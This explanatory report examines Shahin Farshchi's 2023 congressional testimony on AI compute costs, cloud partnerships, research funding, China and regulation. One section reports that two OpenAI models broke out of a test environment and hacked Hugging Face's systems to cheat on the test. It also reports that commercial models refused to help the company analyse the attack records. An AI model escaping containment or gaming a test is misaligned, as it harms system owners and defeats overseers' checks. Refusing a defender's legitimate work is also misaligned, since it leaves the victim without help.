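# Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital and his 2023 testimony to Congress on artificial intelligence

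## Farshchi, Lux Capital and the hearing of June 2023

Shahin Farshchi is an Iranian-American electrical engineer and a partner at Lux Capital, a venture capital firm in New York and California that backs young science and engineering companies. On 22 June 2023 he was one of five witnesses who testified on artificial intelligence before the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. He asked Congress to widen access to computing power and increase research funding for the field's leading investigators.

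The House Science Committee probably wanted to hear from an investor because AI development needs capital. The committee's *Hearing Charter* (2023), a briefing paper for members, lists capital among the inputs to AI, along with data, models, computing power and skilled workers. It puts private American investment in AI at $47.4 billion for 2022, three and a half times China's $13.4 billion. Farshchi made such investments for a living and had trained as a chip designer.

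He also had a financial interest in the subject, because Lux held shares in several AI companies that stood to gain from cheaper computing power. The chief executive of one of them, Hugging Face, sat on the same panel. The official transcript, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that members knew of the connection before either man spoke, because the chairman, Frank Lucas, mentioned while introducing the witnesses that Lux had led Hugging Face's last financing round.

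### How a venture firm earns its money, and how Lux grew

A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young companies in exchange for shares, and profits when a larger company buys one of them or one goes public. Every few years the firm sets up a new fund, usually as a separate partnership. Lux's eighth is named Lux Ventures VIII, L.P. in the *Form D* (2023), a notice it filed with the SEC, the US securities regulator. The investors, or limited partners, supply the money, take no part in choosing companies and can lose no more than they committed, according to Carta's *The anatomy of a modern fund structure*. The general partner manages the fund and picks the investments. Farshchi's title was "General Partner" in 2023, and Lux's website now lists him as "Partner".

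The firm usually charges a yearly fee of about 2 per cent of the money committed and keeps 20 to 30 per cent of the profit once the limited partners have their original money back, according to Holloway's *Carried Interest and Management Fees*. On a fund of $1.15 billion, the size of Lux's eighth, a 2 per cent fee comes to $23 million a year whether the companies do well or badly. If that fund paid out $3 billion, the profit would be $1.85 billion, and a 20 per cent share would be $370 million. These are the industry's customary rates, and Lux's may differ.

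In HuffPost's 2017 interview *Shahin Farshchi*, he observed that startups fail more often than they succeed, so an investor who turned every one down would usually be right. A fund's returns come from the rare company that grows enormous. An investor who depends on such companies has a professional reason to dislike any market that newcomers cannot enter, which is relevant to Farshchi's complaints about the big technology companies in 2023.

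Lux dates from 2000, and its website lists Josh Wolfe, Peter Hébert and Robert Paull as co-founders. Farshchi told Kruse (2016), in the podcast interview *E75*, that the founders bet after the dotcom crash that the next great companies would grow out of the sciences. They began with biotechnology, semiconductors and energy. Lux also started companies itself, including a nuclear-waste business that it set up in its offices around 2008 and hired industry veterans to run. After the Fukushima disaster, the plant's operator became a customer, and the business later sold for almost $400 million, by Farshchi's account. Lux has helped start more than 20 companies, according to Fortune's *Lux's Josh Wolfe on launching Lux Labs and making science fiction reality* (2024).

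When Farshchi spoke to Kruse in 2016, Lux was investing from a $350 million fund and typically put $5 million to $10 million into a company's first large financing round. In August 2019, the firm raised $500 million for early-stage companies and $550 million for more mature ones, according to Marinova's *Lux Capital Raises More Than $1 Billion Across Two New Funds* (2019). That took its total past $2.4 billion, according to *Lux Capital Raises More Than $1 Billion* (2019), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised on the deal. Two more funds in 2021 brought the total above $4 billion, and the eighth fund, which closed in April 2023, two months before the hearing, brought it above $5 billion, according to Cooley's *Lux Capital Closes Lux Ventures VIII at $1.15 Billion* (2023).

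Farshchi told Congress that Lux had five billion dollars in assets under management, a term that normally means the total value of the money and holdings a firm looks after. *Lux 8 + Infinite Potential*, Lux Capital's announcement of its eighth fund, describes the same sum as "committed capital", which is money that investors have promised and may differ from what the holdings would sell for. Those investors are largely charitable, and the announcement mentions foundations, endowments and children's hospitals. Marinova's list also includes technology billionaires.

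Lux raised its ninth fund, its largest so far at $1.5 billion, in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lux Capital Raises $1.5 billion for Its Largest Ever Fund* (2026). Lux Capital's *Announcing Lux Ventures IX*, published that month, gave the firm's total assets under management as $7 billion.

### Farshchi's career and early deals

Farshchi grew up in Albany, California, while his father was a graduate student at nearby Berkeley. He went to high school in Iran and returned to the United States for college, starting at a California community college in the late 1990s. When a member asked at the 2023 hearing what community colleges could do to prepare workers for AI, Farshchi answered first and credited the community college system with his being there.

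From there he went to the University of California, Berkeley, for a degree in electrical engineering and computer science, and then to General Motors, where he worked on hybrid vehicles. He had loved cars as a boy, but he told Kruse that he "wasn't too crazy" about working for a big company. He returned to California for a doctorate at UCLA, designing chips, systems and software to capture and interpret brain signals. In 2004, according to Lux Capital's *Shahin Farshchi, PhD*, he founded a company based on that research. It made small wireless devices to monitor patients while hospital staff moved them. Selling to hospitals was very hard, and he decided not to spend the rest of his life doing it.

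Lux then asked whether he would like to try venture capital, in which he had no experience. The firm had little presence on the West Coast, and he told Kruse that he became its "walking" office there. Lux says he joined in 2006. The HuffPost interview gives 2007, but in November 2016 he said he had been there ten years, which favours the earlier date.

He first invested in chip companies, a field he knew. Silicon Clocks made tiny mechanical resonators to replace the quartz crystals that keep time in electronic devices, and SiBeam made radio chips fast enough to send high-definition video from a handheld device to a television. Larger companies bought both.

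Nervana, a later investment, bears most directly on his testimony. AI developers had been training their systems on graphics processors, which were designed for video images but happened to be good at the arithmetic that AI needs in bulk. Nervana set out to build a chip specifically for that arithmetic. Farshchi expected it to speed up the work by several orders of magnitude. Intel bought the company in 2016. At the hearing, Farshchi returned to the idea that a machine built for one job can be much faster than a general one when he argued that the country could still catch up with the largest owners of computing power.

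The other deals were in machines that move or observe:

- Planet, which former NASA engineers started, puts satellites about the size of a shoebox into orbit to photograph the Earth every day.
- Zoox develops driverless vehicles and now belongs to Amazon.
- Aeva, which Farshchi helped to set up, makes sensors for autonomous machines.

Planet and Aeva both trade on the New York Stock Exchange. Farshchi expected driverless cars too soon. In 2017 he predicted that rapid progress would make them ready for the road within a few years, with only regulators holding them back. In 2023 he told the committee that the technology was "still very early" and that nobody yet knew all the ways it could fail.

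Farshchi led these deals or helped found the companies, which make up only part of what Lux owns. In *Written Testimony Before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*, Farshchi (2023) listed chips, rockets, satellites, driverless cars, virtual reality, automation and tools for building AI applications as his own fields, and credited his partners with surgical robotics, healthcare, therapeutics and cybersecurity. His current Lux profile lists its best-known AI companies, including Hugging Face and the weapons maker Anduril, as the firm's investments. He had led the deal with MosaicML, an AI company that he praised to the committee.

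This record is somewhat awkward because Amazon, which bought Zoox, is one of the three companies whose hold on computing power he warned Congress about. Venture investors need startups to be able to compete with large companies, but they also often need those companies to buy the startups.

### The hearing

OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, not quite seven months before the hearing, and committees in both chambers were taking an interest in AI. The Science Committee handles federal research and standards. Lucas named the relevant agencies: the National Science Foundation, which funds university research; the Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's largest supercomputers; and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had just produced a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Members of the committee had also developed the National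 AI Initiative Act of 2020, which set up a national research strategy. Other committees handle antitrust law, which may help explain why Farshchi, who complained about market concentration, asked this one for research money and shared computing.

According to its charter, the hearing was meant to find ways for the federal government to advance AI "in a trustworthy and beneficial manner for all Americans". The charter's guiding questions covered, among other things, where private research falls short, the benefits and risks of open-source AI, and the consequences of the country falling behind China.

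Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, gave most weight to the last of these. He said that nine of the ten universities publishing the most AI papers were Chinese, and that the American lead was narrowing. He wanted strategic investment and "proper safeguards without overregulation", without copying China's industrial policy. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, thought regulation "may be necessary" so long as it left room for innovation. She also said that only large companies and the richest institutions had enough computing power and training data, the problem Farshchi had come to talk about. She added that, as a member from Silicon Valley, she knew how much American research depends on private capital.

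The witnesses spoke in this order:

- Jason Matheny, president of the nonprofit research organisation RAND and a former White House adviser on technology and national security, wanted developers to assess the risks of very large models before training them and to test them before release.
- Farshchi spoke about competition and research funding.
- Clément Delangue, the French co-founder of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, argued that open science and open source had made the United States the leader in AI.
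- Rumman Chowdhury, a fellow at Harvard who had led work on responsible AI at Twitter, asked for legal protection and money for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses.
- Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted wider public understanding of AI and closer checks on whether policies work.

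They used a few technical terms without explaining them. *Compute* means the chips, data centres and processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Its price prompted much of the discussion. The charter's estimates for training OpenAI's successive models rose from about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 to $4 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and more than $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, an increase of over two thousandfold in four years. Most young companies cannot afford to buy equipment on that scale, so they rent computing power from a *cloud provider* such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon.

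GPT-4 is a *large language model*, an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. In his written statement, Farshchi attributed the recent progress to "attention mechanisms", which let a model weigh how strongly each word in a passage bears on the others. An *open model* is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download. The witnesses usually called this "open source". OpenAI released GPT-2 in this way but kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed, so customers could use them only through OpenAI's own service. Farshchi presented it as a selling point that MosaicML gave customers the whole model, which they could run without sending their data to anyone else.

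The hearing lasted a little over two hours. Each witness had submitted a written statement and had five minutes to speak. Sixteen members then asked questions, and Farshchi answered questions from six of them. His written statement describes Anduril and two other Lux companies that he left out of his spoken one, which adds Runway, a company that makes video from text and images. The record stayed open for another ten days for questions, and the published volume lists written answers from every witness except Chowdhury. Farshchi's answers take up three pages and Matheny's take up eleven.

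The official record dates the hearing to 22 June, but *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), which the website Tech Policy Press published on 25 June, gives the date as 22 July.

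## What Farshchi asked Congress to do about computing power and research money

Farshchi asked Congress to authorise and fund the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme to give researchers shared access to computing power, data and tools. He also wanted federal incentives for companies that could compete with Microsoft, Google and Amazon in renting out computing power, and larger grants for the country's leading AI researchers. He presented these measures partly as a way to stay ahead of China, but most of his argument was about the price of training a model.

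### The argument from cost

In his written statement, Farshchi said that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere spent over $100 million to train their largest language models, and that models for video or numerical problems cost roughly as much. He said only Microsoft, Google and Amazon could supply that much compute. Those companies were also developing AI, and Microsoft and Google already held vast amounts of data to train on. A startup that raised money to compete with them therefore paid much of that money to them.

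He told the committee that Google and Microsoft went further and invested in startups on the condition that they spend the money "solely" on the investor's own computing power. His example was OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft.

Farshchi compared the situation to Standard Oil, which controlled most American oil refining in the late nineteenth century. The comparison is loose, because Standard Oil was one company, while the three cloud providers compete with one another for customers. Farshchi wrote that the concentration already existed, but he was more careful when he spoke, telling the committee only that the country "could see" it without open and fair access to compute.

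NAIRR was then only a plan. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 had created a task force under the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office to design it, and the task force delivered its final report in January 2023. Farshchi hoped the programme would help smaller suppliers sell compute to startups, and perhaps give some to startups directly. He also wanted the government to release its own data. When Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, asked what smaller companies needed, he said developers could not tell whether using certain datasets was illegal or unethical, a doubt that a government supply of data would remove.

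### What it cost to train a model in 2023

The $100 million figure was about right for the best models of the day, since the committee's charter gave a similar estimate for GPT-4. But a useful model could cost far less. MosaicML, a Lux-backed startup Farshchi had praised, released one such model, the open MPT-30B, on the day of the hearing.

Developers measure the compute that goes into training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common approximation multiplies six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. MPT-30B has 30 billion parameters and learned from 1.05 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, according to Databricks' *MPT-30B*, the announcement of the model. The same announcement gives enough detail to estimate what a customer would have paid MosaicML to train such a model on one trillion tokens:

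- One trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP.
- Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision developers normally use for training. MosaicML achieved a little over 35 per cent of the maximum, or about 346 trillion.
- At that speed the job would take about 144,000 chip-hours.
- MosaicML charged $5 per H100-hour, so the bill would be about $720,000.

This estimate covers only the final training run, so salaries, data preparation and failed experiments would add to it. MosaicML actually did most of the training on A100s, an older Nvidia chip that it rented out at $2.50 an hour. The same calculation for those chips, at the 46 per cent utilisation the company reported, gives about $870,000. Both figures are less than one per cent of $100 million.

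Farshchi told the committee that MosaicML's models had "exceeded the performance" of GPT-3. One of them, MPT-30B, outperformed GPT-3 on six of nine tests, with 17 per cent of its parameters and 60 per cent of its training compute. But GPT-3 was three years old by then, and OpenAI had already released GPT-4. The charter put the cost of training GPT-3 at $4 million. On these rough figures, the cost of training a model to match GPT-3 had fallen by about four fifths in three years, while the cost of training the best model had risen at least 25-fold.

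A startup could therefore enter the market for under a million dollars if its customers were content with a model some years behind the best. Delangue told the committee that many were, since a bank's customer-service chatbot doesn't need to explain the meaning of life. But that budget would not be enough to build a rival to GPT-4. Even among small open models, more compute tended to help. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, which were trained with 1.44 and 1.27 times as much compute as MPT-30B, were slightly better at text tasks, although MPT-30B was much better at programming because its training data included more code. Farshchi was right that there was a barrier to building the most capable models, but wrong if he meant that it kept newcomers out of AI altogether.

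MosaicML's use of other suppliers also counts against his claim that the compute came from three companies. It rented its A100s from Oracle and its H100s from CoreWeave, a specialist in AI computing. Still, supply was tight. The company had to move the training run between several clusters of A100s as hardware became available, and its first batch of H100s had only 256.

The cost of training the best models has kept rising. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and he expected the figure to approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. His company needs investors to pay for such training, and his figures were estimates rather than records of spending. If they were even roughly right, Farshchi's figure of $100 million was soon far too low.

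### Investments that return as cloud spending

Farshchi offered the committee no documents to support his claim about investors' conditions. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, later obtained some. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships, and its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

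The staff found that the agreements required the AI developers to spend "a large portion" of the investment on their partner's cloud services. They called this "circular spending". The publicly reported sums, as of January 2025, were these:

| Partnership | Invested by the cloud provider | Cloud spending promised in return |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
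| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Farshchi overstated the condition, because "a large portion" is less than "solely". He was closer to the truth about OpenAI if he meant that it could not use another cloud provider, since Microsoft had been its exclusive provider since 2019. Anthropic bought from both Amazon and Google, but it promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested in it, which is a stronger version of the pattern Farshchi described. He testified months before Amazon announced its partnership with Anthropic in September 2023 and Google agreed to make most of its investment that October.

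The arrangement suits a cloud provider because it limits its possible loss. The provider pays for shares in the startup and gets part of the money back as revenue. If the startup fails, the provider still has the data centres. One company noted internally that it could resell the capacity or use it itself, and would at least recover what it had spent on the equipment. Another had said publicly that separate teams decided on investments and cloud contracts, but FTC staff read documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

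Startups gain from these deals too. OpenAI and Anthropic got discounts on compute, and Anthropic used money from two cloud providers to compete with a developer that a third had financed. This fits poorly with a comparison to Standard Oil. The deals may have hurt startups that had no cloud partner. In 2023 one cloud provider wrote internally that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed computing capacity for short periods but could not commit to long contracts. Some developers waited months for chips.

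The FTC staff did not find that anyone had broken the law, and they left the effect on competition for others to analyse. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, still thought the staff had gone too far. Ferguson voted to publish the findings but objected to the section on what the partnerships might lead to. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Holyoak joined, he argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and advised readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

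The objection does not affect most of the evidence for Farshchi's claim, because the cloud commitments appear in a part of the report that Ferguson and Holyoak accepted. The evidence about startups that could not get chips comes from the part they rejected, though it consists largely of company documents and press reports. Ferguson also shared Farshchi's underlying worry. He wrote that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the big technology companies' dominance, and that the commission should keep those companies from weakening that challenge by controlling AI developers.

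### Whether the government could catch up

Lofgren asked the witnesses whether public compute was still realistic. She said that three companies had nearly all of the necessary capacity, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested to members a month earlier that catching up might be impossible.

Farshchi thought the country could "quickly catch up" if the government paid for machines designed specifically to train large language models. He compared this to the specialised equipment the country had built for the Second World War and the Gulf War. The three companies, he said, had built their data centres for internal use and only later used them to train AI. He relied on the same principle as Nervana, that specialised hardware is faster.

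The engineering principle is sound, but the cloud providers had already acted on it. By 2020 Microsoft had built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI and said the machine was among the five most powerful publicly known in the world. Google and Amazon were designing their own AI chips. A government project would have had to overtake companies that were also building specialised hardware, and Farshchi did not say what that would cost or how long it would take. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in a single quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud computing and AI, according to the FTC staff.

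Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, asked Farshchi whether OpenAI could be profitable. Lieu cited a newspaper report that companies lost money every time someone used their chatbots, and estimates that OpenAI had lost more than $500 million the year before. Farshchi said that he was not close to the company and did not know its commercial plans. He began to explain that AI could eventually benefit the economy, but when Lieu said that this was not the question, Farshchi replied that he did not have an answer.

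Farshchi's answer was honest, but it exposed a gap in his case. He had described OpenAI as dominant without knowing whether it could cover its costs. Cheaper compute would help a startup train a large model, but the startup would still have to pay to run it for every customer. If even OpenAI could not cover that expense, public help with training might produce more companies that lost money.

### Large grants and leading researchers

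Farshchi based his request about research money on a contrast between the Department of Defense, which he said gives substantial sums to the top investigators in a field, and the NSF, which he said tends to spread its money across many more people. He credited the defence approach with producing the founders of OpenAI, and named John Schulman and Jonathan Ho as two researchers whom DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had funded. Both men's best-known papers list their funders.

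Schulman co-founded OpenAI and, in Farshchi's words, went on to "architect ChatGPT". His 2015 paper *Trust Region Policy Optimization* introduced a way to train software by trial and error while limiting how much each update can change its behaviour, so that one bad update does not undo what it has learned. Schulman and his colleagues used the method to teach simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, and to teach software to play Atari games. He later developed a simpler method, PPO, from the same idea, and OpenAI used it in training ChatGPT.

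The paper's acknowledgements support Farshchi, since they list three defence funders, DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Office. But DARPA's money came through a Young Faculty Award and some of the Navy's through a Young Investigator Award, both for promising academics early in their careers, and Schulman was still a doctoral student. That looks more like early support for a laboratory than a concentration of money on the field's established leaders. The experiments also needed little equipment, since training on the Atari games took about 30 hours on a single 16-core computer.

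Farshchi's claim about Ho is less well supported. He called Ho's work the key paper for text-to-image models, and *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) did make a new method practical. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from a picture in many small steps (1,000 in Ho's experiments) until it can turn pure noise into a new image. Ho's version did not take written instructions; later developers added that ability. The acknowledgements list an early-career award from the Office of Naval Research and a graduate fellowship from the NSF, the agency Farshchi had contrasted with DARPA, but no DARPA funding, and Google supplied the chips.

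DARPA may have funded other work by Ho, and the Navy's award is still defence money. But the paper is poor evidence for favouring one funder over the other, because both contributed. It better supports Farshchi's point about compute, since by 2020 even a university project like this relied on hardware from one of the three companies he was worried about.

A broader problem is that Farshchi picked Schulman and Ho because they had succeeded. He did not say how many large defence grants had led nowhere, or how many important results had come from researchers with small NSF grants. He seems to have applied a venture investor's reasoning about rare successes to science. That reasoning may be right, but two successes cannot establish it.

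Farshchi acknowledged a tension between his requests. He had learned from OpenAI's lead that "concentrating resources leads to lopsided results", but he also wanted everyone to have access to the tools of research. He said Congress should do both, but did not suggest how to divide the money. This is hard because one top model costs $100 million. A programme that paid for one would have little left for anyone else, and if it instead shared its compute among thousands of researchers, none of them could train such a model.

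### What became of NAIRR

The NSF launched a NAIRR pilot in January 2024, seven months after the hearing. It connected researchers with computing power and other resources from private partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026). Farshchi had hoped that NAIRR would strengthen competitors of the big cloud providers, but the pilot relied partly on Microsoft, one of those providers, and on OpenAI, which Microsoft had financed.

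The pilot was due to end in January 2026. In September 2025 NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre (*Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, 2025). A year later it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will receive $35 million over five years, according to the centre's own announcement (Bruch, 2026). The money pays for coordination, user support and similar work. The centre may not spend it on research or on buying machines, according to GrantExec's summary of the terms, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Participating federal agencies and private companies have to provide the compute.

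In August 2026 the NSF announced $100 million, through a separate programme, for regional AI computing hubs that states, universities, companies and charities will set up together. The hubs will give researchers, teachers and students more access to computing power. Their total budget is about what Farshchi said it cost to train one leading model in 2023.

Congress has acted more slowly than the NSF. In July 2023, members introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would have established NAIRR in law, but it did not pass before that Congress ended. According to MeriTalk, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced legislation for the same purpose in 2026 because the programme still had no permanent legal status.

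## What Farshchi, Matheny and Delangue said about China and regulation

Farshchi defended public spending on computing power partly as a way to stay ahead of China. Matheny and Delangue also wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI, but each of the three had a different idea of what sustained that lead and what could end it. Those ideas largely explain their views on regulation.

### Where the American lead came from

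Farshchi wrote that to keep its superiority over "countries like China", the United States must invest in compute and give researchers and companies that want to train large models access to government data. Citing the NAIRR task force, he noted that researchers in China published more AI papers and filed more patent applications than those in the United States. He did not show that a shortage of compute explained the difference.

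Delangue thought the American lead in AI came from openness. ChatGPT relies on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 for anyone to use, and developers everywhere build models with free American software such as PyTorch. He told the committee that the field had become less open in recent years and that the lead had shrunk as a result. He thought secrecy slows the United States more than it slows China, but he offered no measurement of either effect.

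In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny warned that a major AI accident in the United States "could dissolve our lead", much as nuclear accidents had turned Americans against nuclear power. He also thought safety would be a commercial advantage. Government testing had made American aircraft, cars and medicines safer, customers came to trust them, and those industries led their markets.

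The comparison is imperfect because foreign drug companies, like American ones, need approval from American regulators to sell in the United States, while anyone can download a foreign AI model without such approval. Safety rules would therefore give American developers an advantage only if customers cared enough about safety to choose American models for it.

Murdick thought Congress was paying too much attention to paper counts. When Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, asked how worried he was about Chinese research, he replied that papers were "an easy place to count" and that investment, talent and job postings mattered too. China also had more than four times as many people as the United States, so it would naturally produce more papers. He did not address Babin's point that Chinese papers attracted nearly the same share of citations as American ones. He included patents among the measures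 that deserved attention, which supports Farshchi's case.

His larger argument was that fear of China, which he said was "never far ahead and never far behind", should not stop Congress from overseeing AI. He also warned that measures against China could backfire. After the United States restricted its satellite companies' dealings with China, Japanese and European companies developed satellites that were not subject to American export rules and took some of the market.

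Lieu, who generally supported open source, asked Delangue how America could lead if its rivals simply copied what it released. Delangue replied that most commercial AI grew out of published papers. That explained how the United States got ahead, but not how it would stay ahead once everyone had the same models. Lieu had no objection to publishing research, but he was asking about products, and he did not see how companies would make money from models they gave away. He moved on before Delangue could answer.

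### The rise of Chinese open models

Chinese developers have since become the largest source of open models on Hugging Face, accounting for 41 per cent of downloads over the past year, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*. Murdick (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, had said that deploying large language models did not seem to be a high priority for China, because a chatbot might produce politically sensitive text, but China's State Council has since called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

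Large American companies make serious use of these Chinese models, although downloads are a poor measure of how much a model is used. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, published the findings of a seven-month investigation into the practice. Airbnb told them that it ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One model helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought it could take six months to replace one that it had built into a larger system. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

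The chairs' report, released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), attributes this demand to low prices, easy customisation and performance close to the best American models. It supports Farshchi's argument in one respect, since public help with compute does seem to produce challengers. Chinese developers are losing a lot of money, but state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute keep them going, and American companies have no open model that competes at the same price. The chairs now want a national effort to build American open models, which is close to what Farshchi asked for. Lucas, however, had told the 2023 hearing that the United States should not copy China's industrial policy.

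State support also partly answers Lieu's question about money. Developers can give models away while someone else covers the losses, then start charging later. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

Lieu was right that rivals would copy American work, but they did not need American companies to release their models first. According to the chairs, major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from closed American models and reproduce their abilities through distillation, which trains one model on another's output. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an earlier report by the House Select Committee on China, judged it "highly likely" that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done the same. Keeping a model closed therefore protects it less than Lieu's question implied, because anyone who can use the model can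 collect its answers.

Distillation also complicates Delangue's position. He told an interviewer in August 2026 that China was "clearly dominating on open models" and might overtake the best American models by the following year. He argued that Chinese laboratories move quickly because they build on one another's published work, while American ones work "in silos". The chairs attribute much of the same progress to copying. Both explanations may be partly true, but Delangue has a commercial interest in his own because Hugging Face's business is hosting open models. Lux shared that interest as an investor in the company. Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*).

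Estimates of the gap support Murdick's more moderate view. The research group Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Mahmood (2026) cited that figure in testimony to the House select committee on China. The chairs argue that even a six-month lead is no longer safe to assume, particularly in cybersecurity. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. By that example the gap had narrowed only a little, but five months is a short time to prepare defences.

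### A break-in at Hugging Face

Delangue can now argue from his own company's experience. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack, but commercial American models refused because the records contained working attack code. The company instead ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own machines, as Stan recounts.

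The episode is evidence against the idea that safety gives American models a commercial advantage. The American models' safeguards could not distinguish the victim from an attacker, so the victim turned to a Chinese model. The episode also supports Delangue's claim that defenders need models they can run themselves.

Delangue went further when an American interviewer asked about a possible US ban on Chinese models. He replied that a ban would weaken defenders and that running a Chinese model inside the United States was completely safe, according to 国际在线's *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功”* (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster's account of the interview. Running a model locally greatly reduces the risk that it will send data to China, as the House chairs accept, but it does not remove behaviour that the developer may have trained into the model. The chairs warn that ordinary tests may miss such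 behaviour.

American policy has moved towards Delangue's position on openness in general. AI News (2025) reported that Hugging Face asked the White House in March 2025 to put open-source development first in its AI Action Plan. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the House Science Committee that the plan had strongly emphasised American leadership in open source. He welcomed open models but distinguished them from the covert distillation of American models, according to *Rep. Van Epps Speaks at SST Budget Hearing* (Office of Rep. Matt Van Epps, 2026).

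Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had warned the same committee about the present situation. According to CSET, Lohn told two subcommittees that if adversaries made the most capable models, American developers would face "an unwelcome choice between capability and security".

### Rules for models and rules for uses

Matheny wanted the government to oversee the largest models before anyone knew what people would do with them. His written statement proposed that:

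- developers assess the risks of a model before training it, and run safety evaluations and red-team tests before releasing it;
- companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models to the government, with suggested thresholds of 1,000 AI chips, 10²⁶ operations and 100 billion parameters;
- cloud providers with federal contracts check who their customers are before letting them train large models;
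- AI developers with federal contracts check their customers too, and protect their models from theft.

He also wanted research into controls built into AI chips that would prevent anyone from training a large model without safeguards.

The most practical part of the plan was to use federal contracts. The government buys cloud services from the same companies that rent compute to AI developers, so it could require those companies to impose safety testing on every customer, including those with no federal business. Matheny compared this to the Common Rule, which protects research participants. A research organisation with a federal contract must make its partners follow that rule too.

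Matheny's conditions would work best if a few cloud providers supplied nearly all the compute, a situation Farshchi wanted to end. If startups could rent from dozens of smaller suppliers without federal contracts, the conditions would reach fewer of them. Neither man raised this conflict at the hearing.

Delangue preferred to regulate particular uses. He said that AI, like software, was too broad for one set of rules, and that Congress should concentrate on the applications and industries with the most risk. Lucas had raised a similar idea with Matheny, using the Transportation Department's authority over driverless cars as an example. Matheny answered that with the largest models "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases".

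Rules based on how AI is used work for a bank's lending software, because a regulator already supervises the bank. They do much less to stop a criminal who downloads a model to break into computers, since hacking is already illegal and nobody can recall a model after its release. For that reason, Matheny told Babin that developers should test the largest models for help with cyber and biological weapons before publishing them. The House chairs found that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute, which supports his argument. But an American testing requirement would not have stopped Zhipu, a Chinese company, from releasing it. Testing can also be dangerous, since the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing a test at the time.

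Delangue's and Matheny's views were closer than this contrast suggests. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, Delangue (2023) accepted that fully open systems can attract malicious users and said that every AI system, open or closed, needs documentation and ways to reduce its risks. He supported releasing models in stages and restricting access to sensitive ones. Both men asked for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

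### Licensing or registration

Lofgren asked the witnesses to choose between licensing, under which a developer needs permission to proceed, and registration, under which it only has to tell the authorities. She leaned towards registration, saying that Congress often did not know enough to design a licence and that even the developers did not fully understand their models. Registration would still allow outsiders to audit the models.

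Chowdhury answered that heavy licensing would stop students from experimenting, and suggested that a licence might apply only when a product affected enough people. She was the panel's strongest advocate of oversight in general. In *Submitted Written Testimony for Full Committee Hearing*, Chowdhury (2023) compared oversight to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster because they know they can stop. She told the committee that when the large companies she advised decided against using an AI system, it was nearly always because they could not predict what it would do or tell whether it might break the law. Clear standards, she said, would show them where they could safely innovate.

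That was a consultant's recollection rather than a survey, and companies such as Airbnb have since adopted AI widely without waiting for new federal standards. She made a more specific request that Congress give legal protection to independent researchers who look for flaws in AI systems, because they risk private lawsuits under anti-hacking law.

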